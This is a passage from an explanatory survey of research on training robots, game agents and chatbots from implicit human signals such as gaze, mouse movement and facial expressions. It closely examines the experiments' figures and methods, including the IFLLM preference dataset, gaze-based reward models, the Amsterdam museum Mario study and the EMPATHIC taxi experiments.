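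Eight people moved forks and spoons in four ways: with their bare hands, with a hand-held robot gripper, with a "leader" arm that they moved directly, and with a leader arm while a second, "follower" arm copied its movements at a distance. With the last device, they looked significantly more at the gripper and less at the objects. The operator can't feel what the follower touches, and the follower moves with a slight delay, so the operator has to monitor it more by eye. Another eight people used their bare hands and two headset displays. They looked at the objects less when the headset showed the scene from above than when it showed a first-person view.

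Ishida and colleagues then trained a gaze predictor on the recordings from each of the four devices and applied all the predictors to the same robot demonstrations. During training, they left the image intact around the predicted gaze and blended a distracting pattern into the rest. The robot had to pick up a fork and place it in a cup, with 16 trials per result:

| Source of gaze | Pick | Place | Pick, with distractors | Place, with distractors |
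|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 43.8% | 93.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| Bare hands | 75.0% | 100.0% | 68.8% | 81.3% |
| Hand-held gripper | 75.0% | 31.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Leader arm only | 37.5% | 62.5% | 31.3% | 50.0% |
| Leader and follower arms | 0.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Gaze from the leader–follower device reduced the policy's successful fork picks from 7 to 0 out of 16. Bare-hand gaze raised them from 7 to 12, which could be chance with so few trials, but the drop to 0 is hard to explain by chance. Ishida and colleagues suggest that looking at the gripper adds little because the robot can already get the gripper's position from its joints. Their training method probably made the result worse, since a gaze prediction centred on the gripper leaves the fork covered by the pattern.

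*GazeAct* uses a robot from the same leader–follower family, yet its operators' gaze helped. The operators could switch to close-up views from the wrist cameras, and the small λ let the model ignore unhelpful gaze, whereas the Toyota method altered the images. Telling operators where to look can also reduce the problem. When the Toyota researchers asked participants to look at the fork and then at its destination, participants looked at those objects more with every device, but in the headset experiment the instruction made the task more tiring.

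### Marking the image or sharpening part of it

Zhou and colleagues draw a crosshair on the robot's camera image, both in training and when the robot works alone. In training, it marks where the operator looked. When the robot works alone, a small network predicts that location, with an average error of about 10 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Average success rose from 26.3% without gaze to 56.0% with it, although folding a towel hardly improved. Removing the crosshair from a trained bowl-stacking policy reduced success from 72% to 58%, compared with 38% for a policy that had never used gaze. So the policy had learned something lasting from the crosshairs, but it also benefited from a new predicted location in every frame.

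In the experiments, operators also looked ahead of their movements. When catching a rolling ball, they looked at a point in its path almost a second before moving the arm, and the ball arrived there about half a second after the arm started. While clearing a table, they looked at the next object a median of 1.7 seconds before the gripper closed on it. This foresight seems useful. A crosshair on the ball's current position gave a success rate of 12%, no better than the 14% without a crosshair. Success was 38% with the crosshair at a calculated future position and 52% with it at the predicted gaze point, but 50 trials each are too few to be confident that these last two differ.

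Foveated robot vision uses gaze to save computation. The human eye sees fine detail only in a small central area, the fovea, and turns to point it at whatever needs inspection. In *Look, Focus, Act*, Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to predict its operator's gaze and divided each image into 20 patches, with small ones around the gaze and larger ones further out. Using these instead of the 324 small patches needed to cover the same area cut the image-processing network's computation by 94%.

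When both versions started from pretrained image networks, the best foveated version succeeded 51% of the time and the full-detail version 45%, averaged over six simulated tasks with distractors. In two tasks on a real robot, neither version was consistently better, and the differences never exceeded 8 percentage points. One person provided all the demonstrations for each task, so the experiments don't show whether a robot could learn from several people with different gaze habits.

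Pani and Yang tried a simple form of foveation, reducing detail away from the predicted gaze, and success on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 85.9% to 78.5%. They suspect that the robot needed the surroundings to judge positions. Krauss and Yairi's Atari agents similarly performed worse when they saw only what players looked at.

Robots can also learn where to look without human gaze data. In *EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026), a robot with one fixed stereo camera turns two virtual eyes towards a point and processes that area in the most detail. It learns where to look through reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the resulting view helps the arm's policy predict the movements in recorded demonstrations. The robot matched a policy with additional wrist cameras when those cameras had a clear view (69% against 64%), and did much better when the object in the gripper blocked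 them (48% against 22%). Hari and colleagues compared learned gaze with ordinary cameras, not with recorded human gaze, but their results weaken the case for collecting eye movements if the only aim is to direct a robot's vision.

### Gaze as an instruction

A robot cannot learn from training which of two cups someone wants today. In *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user shows a humanoid robot which cup they want by looking at it. The user looks on purpose, so the gaze is closer to pointing than to implicit feedback.

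The user wears eye-tracking glasses and says a keyword while looking at the target. Software outlines the object at the gaze point in the glasses' video, then compares its visual features with those of every object in the robot's view and selects the most similar. If the task depends on one part, such as a hammer's handle, a second comparison finds the matching point within that object. The software draws an outline around the target in the robot's image and, for such tasks, adds a heatmap. It also feeds the target's position and appearance directly into the part of the model that generates movements. The written instruction can then be as vague as "handover the outlined object to the human". The robot keeps tracking the target, so the user can look away until choosing another target.

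Zuo and colleagues tested this on a Unitree G1 robot with 50 trials for each of 15 tasks:

| Method | Average success, all 15 tasks | Success, 5 tasks aimed at part of an object |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 23.2% | 21.2% |
| RoboGround (finds the object from a description) | 39.6% | 29.6% |
| ControlVLA (finds the object from a description) | 41.5% | 31.6% |
| User's gaze | 83.5% | 72.4% |

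Gaze had the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 tasks. The exception was choosing between familiar patterned cups, where RoboGround succeeded in 94% of trials and gaze in 92%. Changing the target after the robot had started moving was harder. The robot switched successfully in 14 of 30 trials with gaze, compared with 4 and 5 for the two methods that relied on descriptions.

Gaze identified objects better than the language-based detectors did, but the comparison doesn't establish that gaze is the best way to point, because a tap on the robot's camera image could supply the same outline. The matching step relies on appearance, so with two identical white cups the software would have little basis for choosing the one the user looked at. The test objects differed in colour, pattern or shape. Training needed no eye tracker because annotators marked the targets in the recordings afterwards.

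Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that people may look at things they don't want the robot to touch, though their keyword reduces this risk. *Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead counts only fixations of at least two seconds, about six times the average for the younger museum visitors in Sirotkina's study. A general-purpose vision-language model then infers the task from the objects the user stared at. The best model inferred the right task in 94% of laboratory scenes and 73% of more varied ones. The system took less than half as much of the user's time as a gaze-operated control panel, but participants preferred the panel because it gave them more control over what the robot did.

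## Readers' gaze as a preference signal for chatbots: the IFLLM dataset

Chatbot developers want to know which of two answers people prefer, but only 1–3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (June 2026), Chang, Gomez and colleagues tested whether the way people read an answer could supply the missing feedback. They treated gaze as a sign of preference, rather than of attention as in the work on robots and Atari agents, on the assumption that people read more of an answer they like.

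The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker picked a Wikipedia topic and asked chatbots at least three questions about it. In about half of the tasks, the website showed answers from two chatbots side by side and the worker chose the better one. In the rest, the worker rated a single answer from 1 to 5. The answers came from DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. About every 0.1 seconds, the website stored the positions of the mouse and the worker's gaze, and the text character of the answer at each position. Workers consented to this, and the website stored no video.

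The resulting dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 questions from 59 workers, after 24 others were excluded for poor data. Chang and colleagues estimated gaze with WebGazer, the less accurate webcam tracker in Belopolsky and Perdreau's comparison, and used large type and wide line spacing to reduce the effect of its errors.

### From reading behaviour to a predicted preference

Suppose a reader spends 20 seconds on the left answer and reaches character 950 of 1,000, and spends 8 seconds on the right answer and reaches character 320 of 800. The software turns this into features such as the furthest character reached (950 and 320), that position as a share of the answer's length (0.95 and 0.40), and the difference in reading time (12 seconds). It also computes the average reading position in each of 20 time slices. Nearly all the gaze features have a mouse counterpart, and the lengths of the question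 and answers are also features.

A random forest of 100 decision trees then predicts which answer the worker chose. Each tree applies up to five yes-or-no tests in sequence, such as whether the worker got further through the left answer than the right. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the training pairs, and the forest averages their estimates. The forest is therefore a reaction mapping trained on explicit feedback, namely the workers' choices.

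There is independent evidence that people read less of an answer they reject. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) considered webcams too imprecise to track reading, so they blurred all the text except the part under the mouse. Their 300 crowd workers skipped about 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. They also went back to the chosen answer in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%.

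Still, someone may stop reading early because the first paragraph answered the question. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a similar problem with copying. If users like 60% of answers but copy only 30% of those they like, they leave 82% of all answers uncopied, including many they liked, which make up about half of the uncopied answers. People also copy factual answers more readily than small talk. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate separately whether the user liked an answer and whether people tend to copy that kind of answer, though they tested this on simulated reactions. The IFLLM forest partly avoids the problem because it learns from stated preferences what stopping early usually means.

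### Training a model on the predictions

Chang and colleagues used the predictions to train eight small language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the chatbots' answers, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs only pairs of answers and a label for the preferred answer in each pair. Kiegeland et al. (2024), in *The Pupil Becomes the Master*, had already combined DPO with eye-tracking feedback to control the sentiment of generated text.

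DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this training. For each pair, it minimises

−log σ(β × [log(p₁ ÷ q₁) − log(p₂ ÷ q₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model would write the preferred and the rejected answer, and q₁ and q₂ are the frozen copy's probabilities for the same answers. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. At the start, the model and its copy give the same probabilities, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63. Training therefore shifts the model towards the kind of answer that readers preferred, according to the forest's predictions. Once trained, the model needs no mouse or webcam data to write answers.

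The researchers made two changes to this method. They used a variant that gives more weight to pairs where the prediction was confident. They also added a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, because DPO often made both answers less likely.

To measure the effect, they had each model answer 300 new questions before and after DPO. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored both versions from 1 to 10. The last column of the table shows the average rise in score:

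| Source of the preferences | Accuracy on 695 pairs | Quality gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads only the text | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Forest with gaze and mouse | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Forest with mouse, no gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Forest with gaze, no mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Workers' stated preferences | not applicable | 0.11 |

### The gain comes from the mouse

In their abstract, Chang and colleagues report that implicit feedback raises accuracy from 55% to 64% and nearly triples the improvement in quality. Only the forest with both gaze and mouse data reached 64%, but the near-tripling, from 0.12 to 0.35, came from the forest without gaze data. Adding gaze cut the gain almost in half, and gaze without the mouse was no better than text.

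Each gain has a standard error of about 0.05, so 0.11, 0.12 and 0.19 are hard to tell apart, but 0.35 is clearly above the text model's 0.12. The mouse-only forest also produced a larger gain than the text model for six of the eight language models. The absolute effect is modest, since the average score rose from about 4.8 to 5.2 out of 10.

The mouse was successful partly because long answers didn't fit in their boxes, so readers had to move the mouse over an answer to scroll through it. With short answers, the mouse and gaze positions were only weakly correlated, and the forest relied more on gaze. The gain from the mouse-only forest was 0.22 for short answers and 0.43 for long ones. The mouse may therefore be less useful in an interface that shows the whole answer at once. Phones have no mouse, although scrolling on them might provide some of the same information.

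The last row of the table is strange because the mouse-only predictions trained better models than the workers' stated preferences did, even though the forests learned from those preferences and got more than a third of them wrong. Chang and colleagues point out that they had to use ordinary DPO for the stated preferences, which came without a confidence level. That can't be the whole explanation, because the text model's predictions did have confidence levels and produced a gain of only 0.12. Until someone explains or repeats this result, there is reason for some caution about the 0.35.

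### Problems with the accuracy figures

The accuracies come from five-fold cross-validation. Chang and colleagues split the pairs into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. This is a fair test only if the test pairs have no influence on the model. But before cross-validating, they trained a forest on all the pairs and kept only its 50 most important features. A feature that matched the preferences in the test pairs by luck was therefore more likely to be kept.

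Without this selection, the forest reached 60.7%. It might do better with properly selected features, but the researchers would have to repeat the selection within each training set to find out. The figures without gaze and without the mouse have the same flaw because they use the same list of features. The contribution of gaze is doubtful anyway, since it added 1.5 percentage points and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point.

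Chang and colleagues don't mention keeping each worker's data in a single part, and 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, so this was probably closer to a within-person test. However, the forest's predictions didn't improve when its inputs included which of the five most active workers had read the answers, so it may not have relied much on identifying individuals.

The rating questions could be another source of error. They appeared below the answers, and some of the mouse features include the time workers spent on those questions. If workers tended to move the mouse across the better answer on the way to rating it, the forest may have partly detected the explicit rating, a signal that would be missing in a chatbot without such questions.

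Most chatbots also show one answer at a time, and the results for single answers were much weaker. The forest explained only about 5% of the variation in their ratings. The researchers suspect that workers used the scale differently, and they noticed that workers rarely changed their rating within a session. Predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one went better, with 62.9% accuracy on 248 examples.

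### A small human check and a need for new readers

The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, could have favoured some models because their answers were shorter. Its instructions called for answers that weren't verbose, and DPO with the mouse-only forest reduced the average length from 229 to 203. But DPO with the gaze-only forest made answers just as short and gained only 0.11, so brevity alone doesn't explain the difference.

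Chang and colleagues also paid Mechanical Turk workers to compare answers to 30 questions from versions of one model, Llama 3.2 3B. The workers preferred the version trained with the gaze-and-mouse forest in 50% of comparisons and the earlier version in 37%. They preferred the version trained with the text model in 29% and the earlier version in 48%. These results support using reading behaviour, but the workers never judged the mouse-only version, which had the headline gain of 0.35.

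The paper reports the human raters' overall score for the text-trained version as 0.41 points below the earlier version's in one table and 0.05 below in another. The 0.41 figure is identical to the score for a separate question that asked workers to compare the two answers, so it is probably a copying error. If 0.05 is correct, training on text appears to have done little or no harm.

The forest can't score an answer until someone has read it, whereas a reward model that uses only text can score thousands of new answers during training. IFLLM avoided this problem by training on answers that workers had already read, but another round of training on the improved model's answers would require new recordings. A company with millions of users could collect these recordings continuously. Chang and colleagues hope for such a cycle but warn that it could encourage companies to track people without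 consent.

### Reward models with predicted gaze

Predicting gaze from the text also avoids the need for readers. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach in GazeReward. Two existing networks, trained on recordings of people reading other texts, estimate measures such as the total time a reader would spend on each word. The reward model receives these estimates along with the answer and outputs a score. If two answers score 1.2 and 0.4, the estimated probability that people prefer the first is σ(1.2 − 0.4), or 69%.

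With the best settings, predicted gaze raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Llama 3 8B from 65.5% to 71.5% on OASST1, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another collection, HelpSteer2. On a third benchmark, RewardBench, accuracy rose from 41.2%, which is worse than guessing, to 60.5%. The paper reports this relative increase as a gain of more than 40%.

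These gains are hard to interpret. Unlike IFLLM's recordings, predicted gaze adds no information about a particular reader, because the software calculates it from the same words that the reward model already has. It could still help by marking words that people tend to dwell on. But the extra input also makes the model slightly larger, and a larger network accounted for part of AGIL's gain in Atari. Giving the reward model shuffled gaze values would show whether the predictions themselves matter.

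In a follow-up from November 2026, *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, because people take in several letters on either side of the point they look at. This raised GazeReward's accuracy on OASST1 from 69.2% to 74.8%, but the baseline was unstable, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points across six runs. The baseline also already used predicted gaze, so the experiment doesn't show whether using gaze works better than leaving it out.

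Readers of English see further to the right than to the left, and the learned spread usually extended further to the right too. But an equal spread in both directions reached 74.2%, so resembling human vision made little difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that spreading the values makes the model less sensitive to errors in individual predictions.

### Recorded gaze from the laboratory

The OASST-ETC dataset (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, *OASST-ETC Dataset*, 2025) contains eye movements recorded from 24 people in a laboratory as they read pairs of answers from OASST1, one after the other. An eye tracker sampled their gaze 60 times a second. They spent slightly more time per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones.

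This seems to contradict IFLLM, where people spent longer on the answer they liked, but both findings can be true because the preferred answers in OASST-ETC were longer. For example, reading 60 preferred words at 0.50 seconds each takes 30 seconds, while reading 50 rejected words at 0.55 seconds each takes 27.5. The labels also differ, because "preferred" in OASST-ETC refers to the ratings in the original collection, not to the choice of the person whose gaze was recorded. A reward model that treats long reading times as approval could get opposite results depending on whether it counts seconds per answer or per word.

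The researchers then ran one of GazeReward's two gaze predictors on the same answers. The difference in reading time shrank by about 40%, and the difference in the number of fixations was no longer significant. For answers on which all readers agreed, no significant difference remained in any of the three measures. Yet this predictor had produced GazeReward's best result on OASST1, so it is less likely that GazeReward works by reproducing how people read answers they like.

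*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) also used recorded gaze, but with pictures. Thirty people each completed 60 trials in which they saw a written prompt and pressed a key to choose between two AI-generated images. Gaze data sampled 250 times a second predicted their choices with 75.1% accuracy in a cross-person test.

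Nearly all of this accuracy came from the last fixation, which alone gave 76%. Without it, accuracy fell to 67.6%. People divided their gaze almost equally between the images until about a second before pressing the key, then settled on the one they were about to choose. This signal is less useful than it seems, because a system that waits for the final second might as well wait for the key press. Someone reading a single chatbot answer may never make such a choice. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore consider it premature to train reward models from gaze alone.

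They see more promise in using gaze to judge how reliable an explicit choice is. The number of times people looked back and forth between the images predicted whether their choice was confident or uncertain with 66.1% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for response time and 55.0% for always guessing "uncertain". De Langis and colleagues found a similar pattern with text, where people who looked back and forth between two answers were more likely to disagree with other raters. Developers could give less weight in training to choices that seem uncertain, or ask someone else to check them.

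## Facial expressions in place of button presses: the Amsterdam museum study

Researchers have also tried using facial expressions instead of button presses as evaluative feedback for training agents. In one large experiment, 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario while a camera recorded their faces. The agent learned through TAMER, the method mentioned earlier that shares feedback among recent actions. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed it for people who can judge an agent's behaviour but may not know how to program.

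### How TAMER learns from approval

A TAMER agent learns to predict how much the trainer will approve of each possible action, and then picks the action with the highest prediction. Whenever the trainer presses a button, the agent corrects its prediction for what it has just done:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [h − H(s, a)]

H(s, a) is the predicted feedback for action a in situation s, h is the feedback the trainer gave, and α sets the size of the correction.

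Suppose Mario is running towards a pit and α is 0.5. The agent predicts 0.2 for running on and 0 for jumping, so it runs on and falls in. The trainer presses the −1 button, and the prediction for running on drops to 0.2 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.2) = −0.4. At the next pit, jumping has the higher prediction, so the agent jumps. The trainer presses +1, and the prediction for jumping rises to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5.

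The agent tried jumping only because the trainer had punished running. Knox and Stone found that punishment usually prompted enough exploration, as long as the trainer knew which actions were bad. Their version adjusts the weights of features, such as the presence of a pit, so what the agent learns at one pit also applies to others. The agent doesn't update these weights when the trainer presses nothing, because the trainer may be distracted or have left.

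Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER uses only the immediate feedback, on the assumption that a trainer who approves of an action has already considered its consequences.

Agents learn quickly from human trainers. In Tetris, agents with human trainers cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, while programs that learned alone cleared five or fewer at that point. The best of those programs later cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

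### Why replace the buttons?

In the museum, trainers pressed the buttons more and more often early in the session and then much less, although nobody trained for longer than 15 minutes. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, the main paper on the experiment, suggests that people get tired of pressing and that their facial expressions could keep providing feedback.

Tiredness may not be the only reason. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent any better. A trainer who has given up or is satisfied may not smile or frown much either.

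Another option is to prompt more button presses. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues programmed Tetris agents to make worse moves when feedback became rare. Across all trainers, this didn't significantly increase the number of presses, and the agents learned less than agents that always made the move they rated highest. The more successful trainers did seem to press more often in response, but their agents played no better.

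A second experiment in the same paper is more encouraging for implicit feedback. Thirty people believed they were only critiquing a recording of an agent, while 27 others knew they were teaching one. Both groups pressed the buttons about equally often, and their agents learned equally well. People may therefore be able to give useful feedback without thinking of themselves as teachers, although everyone in this experiment pressed the buttons deliberately.

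### Early systems that read faces

Broekens (2007), in *Affect and Learning*, had a person watch a simulated robot learn a task. Software used a camera and nine stickers on the person's face to recognize expressions, then converted them into fixed numbers, positive for pleasant expressions and negative for unpleasant ones. The robot learned faster with these numbers than without them. It also received the normal reward for the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have learned from facial expressions alone.

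In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) had a simulated agent learn what a user's expressions meant instead of fixing their meaning in advance. The agent had to choose a grip that suited an object, a task inspired by artificial hands. When it chose badly, the user pressed a button that gave it a reward of −5 and sent it back to the start. The agent saw only 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, and learned which facial positions tended to come before a button press. Eventually it switched from grip to grip until the user looked pleased, and only then moved towards the object.

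When each of 15 rounds introduced a new object, the user pressed the button 137 times on average with the agent that used facial expressions, compared with 624 times with an agent that learned from the button alone. But the button-only agent identified objects only by number, so it could not apply what it had learned about earlier objects to a new one. In the simplest setting, with only two grips, it did better than the agent that used facial expressions. All the data also came from one well-trained user. The researchers had asked this user to be as expressive as possible and to use simple, repeatable expressions, which made the feedback closer to a signalling system than to spontaneous reactions.

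*DQN-TAMER* addresses a weakness of TAMER, which stops improving when the feedback stops. The agent makes two predictions for each action, one of the human feedback and one of the long-term reward from the task, and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum. The weight on predicted feedback shrinks by 0.01% at every step, so it halves after about 6,900 steps. Human feedback guides early exploration, and the agent's later choices depend mainly on the task reward.

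The main tests used programs that simulated people, giving positive feedback whenever the agent moved closer to its goal. The researchers also demonstrated the method on a small robot car in a real maze, using a real person's facial expressions as feedback. An existing expression classifier counted "happy" as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness as −1, and got the sign wrong about 15% of the time. The researchers report that the car learned well but give no figures for the demonstration, so it's unclear how much the faces contributed.

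### The experiment at the museum

The Amsterdam experiment tested ordinary people instead of a cooperative expert. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) first reported it, and the analysis of facial expressions followed in 2020. The 561 visitors were aged 6 to 72, and 352 were children. They came in groups of up to four, usually families or friends, and sat at separate tables in the same room. Each person trained their own agent for up to 15 minutes, using one key for +1 and another for −1.

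The game gave 100 points for finishing a level and 1 for a coin or a dead monster, and took off 10 for dying and 0.01 for every time step. When the lead researcher trained the agent on the first level, it reached 120 points within 12 games. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm needs about 500 games to do as well, which is far too many for a museum visit.

The researchers created four conditions by varying whether visitors were told that happy and sad faces would count as feedback in addition to key presses, and whether they had a leaderboard with everyone's first name, score and rank. In all four, only the key presses trained the agent, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in a museum.

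The researchers excluded 63 people for reasons such as lacking parental consent or pressing keys at random, which left 498. They also dropped 31 people from the face tracking, for example because they talked, chewed gum or covered their faces. A home product would have to work for people who do these things.

### Predicting the key presses from faces

The researchers cut out a two-second video clip centred on each of about 207,000 key presses. One part of a neural network analysed the face in each frame, and another part tracked how the face changed over the clip. In a cross-person test, the network predicted whether the person had pressed the positive or the negative key.

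| Condition | People | Accuracy, positive presses | Accuracy, negative presses | Accuracy, all presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Told that faces count | 100 | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Leaderboard and told that faces count | 154 | 79% | 75% | 78% |

Random guessing was right about half the time. Always guessing the more common key would have been a tougher baseline, right about 58% of the time in the two conditions where visitors believed their faces counted, judging by the mix of random guesses. Averaging the accuracies for positive and negative presses removes the effect of this imbalance and leaves the conditions in the same order, with averages from about 66% to 77%.

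The mix of guesses also suggests that the researchers trained a separate network for each condition. If so, the leaderboard networks learned from more people, which could explain part of their lead. Group size can't explain why the network did better when visitors believed that their faces counted than in the keys-only condition, since the keys-only group was slightly larger.

### Posed faces are easier to read

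To find out why accuracy differed, the researchers tracked 512 points on each face and measured how much the points moved around the time of each key press. Visitors who believed that their faces counted moved their mouths more than the keys-only group, and the researchers conclude that these visitors exaggerated their expressions. The exaggeration made their faces easier to read, but it also made the expressions explicit feedback, because a smile meant for the agent is as deliberate as a key press.

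Posing may also be tiring, which would be a drawback in a method meant to relieve tired trainers. The researchers didn't let visitors practise beforehand because they worried that people would get tired of making faces. Posing didn't reduce the number of key presses, however. Li and colleagues found that agents ended up slightly worse when their trainers believed that faces counted, but the difference could be due to chance.

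The leaderboard is more interesting for implicit feedback because the researchers hadn't told these visitors to use their faces. It increased movement across almost the whole face, and accuracy was 73%. People's spontaneous expressions can therefore become easier to read when they care more about the result. The owner of a robot vacuum is unlikely to be competing with anyone, so the 66% from the keys-only condition is probably a better guide to everyday use. Even that figure comes from people who were concentrating on judging the agent and had agreed to be filmed.

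### Training agents on the predictions

The researchers then replayed each recorded training session with the network's guess in place of every key press. For comparison, they trained other agents on random feedback and on two versions of the original presses. One version kept the weights that TAMER computes when it shares several presses among recent actions. The other reduced each piece of feedback to approval or disapproval, which is what a network with 100% accuracy would have produced. They saved each agent every 200 steps and tested it on 20 games.

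In three of the four conditions, the predicted feedback worked only a little better than random feedback. It did better in the fourth, which had both the leaderboard and the instruction about faces. Agents there scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for plain approval and disapproval. Finishing one level is worth 100 points, so most of these games must have ended before the agent finished the first level.

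Better face reading alone wouldn't solve this, because even perfect guesses would have produced only about 20 points. All the agents improved at first and then got worse. The researchers noticed that once Mario could run to the right, trainers began to teach him harder things that earn no points, such as picking up mushrooms, which meant discouraging him from running. Agents that learned from the weighted presses later recovered, but those that learned only whether trainers approved or disapproved didn't. A useful face reader may therefore have to estimate how strongly people approve, which is harder than telling a smile from a frown.

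### From a replay to live learning

The replay shows that a stranger's face can give enough information to train an agent a little, at least when the person is competing and posing. It doesn't show that an agent could learn from faces without button presses, because the key presses determined which two seconds of video were fed to the network. A live system would have to find those moments itself and ignore the smiles that people exchange with their families.

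The agents in the replay also had no control over what happened in the recordings. The recorded Mario had learned from the real key presses, so the trainers never saw the effects of the network's mistakes. In a live session, a misread smile could reinforce a bad habit and lead to more confusing reactions. But the trainer might also notice the habit and frown more strongly, so live learning could turn out better or worse than the replay.

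The grip-selection agent did learn live, though from one coached user, and the robot car did so in a demonstration without figures. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* also describes a tutoring robot that used children's facial expressions as part of its reward. Over two months in preschool classrooms, the robot adapted how it motivated each of 34 children. Faces were easier to use here because the robot was trying to keep the children engaged, and their expressions were fairly direct evidence of engagement. A smile at Mario is much weaker evidence of whether he should have jumped, and it may be weaker still when the person smiling isn't trying to teach, like the observers in the experiments of Cui and colleagues.

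## Learning rewards from observers who were not asked to teach: the EMPATHIC experiments

The visitors in Amsterdam knew they were training an agent, but Cui and colleagues wanted agents to learn from people who only watch, like the woman on the sofa who frowns at her robot vacuum. Their framework, EMPATHIC, needs recordings of people who care how an agent performs and a way to know what they thought of each event without asking them. No stage requires ratings or button presses.

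### A reward that only the observer knows

Cui and colleagues define a problem called learning from implicit human feedback, in which the reward function is hidden in the observer's mind. They call it Rᴴ, with H for human. The agent can see the situation, its own actions and the observer's reactions, which follow an observation function:

Ξ(x | situations and actions so far, Rᴴ)

This is the probability that the observer shows reaction x, given what the agent has done and what the observer wants. The agent has to maximise the total reward under Rᴴ without ever receiving that reward.

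Suppose people who hate noise wince 60% of the time when a robot vacuum bumps a chair, and people who don't mind noise wince 10% of the time. A wince is six times as likely from someone who hates noise, so it is evidence about Rᴴ. The problem resembles a partially observable Markov decision process, where an agent infers hidden facts about its surroundings, except that here the hidden fact is what the person wants.

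The definition assumes that Rᴴ is fixed but allows reactions to change. Someone who has watched the vacuum hit the same chair ten times may stop wincing but still dislike the collisions.

### Two stages

Nobody knows the observation function for real people, so EMPATHIC learns the opposite mapping, from reactions to rewards. In the first stage, people watch an agent perform a task with known rewards, and a neural network, called the reaction mapping, learns to estimate those rewards from the people's faces. In the second stage, someone watches an agent whose rewards are unknown, and the network estimates them from that person's face.

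The first stage works only if the observers want the agent to earn reward. If they enjoyed watching crashes, the network would learn that a delighted face means a penalty. Cui and colleagues therefore paid people according to the agent's score, so a crash cost them money.

The network's input includes the observer's face but not the task. If the input also showed a taxi reaching a passenger, the network could learn that passengers are worth +6 and ignore the face, and what it learned would be useless in a task without passengers. The drawback is that the network can't use the situation to interpret an ambiguous expression.

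### The taxi game

In the training task, a taxi drove around an 8 by 8 grid. Its reward was +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for hitting a roadblock and −5 for hitting a parked car. The taxi repeatedly picked one of these three kinds of object at random and headed for it, but occasionally switched targets on the way. Cui and colleagues hoped that these switches would surprise people and make them react more.

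Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched three rounds each. They started with $12 in poker chips and spent $4 per round to lease a taxi, which then earned or lost them a dollar per point. They could choose which taxi to lease. The choice affected only the taxi's appearance, but was meant to make them care more about the result. The researchers told them their reactions were being recorded for research, but didn't ask them to teach or be expressive.

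Before building the network, the six researchers tested whether the faces contained enough information. They watched one recording of each observer alongside a version of the game in which coloured masks hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object by reward. Their average rank correlation with the true order was 0.21, equivalent to ordering about 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of the six reached 0.57, or 78% of pairs, and was the only one to beat chance clearly, while another did worse than chance.

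This exercise gave them a list of seven useful gestures: smiling, pouting, raising the eyebrows, frowning, nodding, shaking the head and rolling the eyes. Two of the researchers then marked these gestures in all the videos without seeing the game.

### From a face to three probabilities

OpenFace 2.0 extracts action units and head movements from the video, and the software merges neighbouring frames into short slices. For each event, the network receives the slice containing the event and the next twelve, so every estimate is delayed until the later slices are available. The researchers also tried windows that began before the event, to capture reactions from people who saw a crash coming, but an automatic search over the settings selected a window that began with the event.

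The network outputs a probability for each of the three rewards. It was also trained to predict the researchers' gesture labels, which made it more likely to use movements that people had found informative.

Cui and colleagues also trained networks to predict other quantities from faces, such as whether each of the taxi's moves was the best available. These networks memorised their training data and failed on new recordings. The researchers suspect this happened because a face barely changes from one move to the next, while the correct answer may flip. EMPATHIC therefore interprets faces only when the taxi hits or picks up something.

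### Updating six possible reward rankings

In the live test, the agent knows the three possible rewards but not which object carries which. Three objects can be matched with three rewards in six ways, called reward rankings. The agent starts by treating all six as equally likely and updates them after each event:

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(m)

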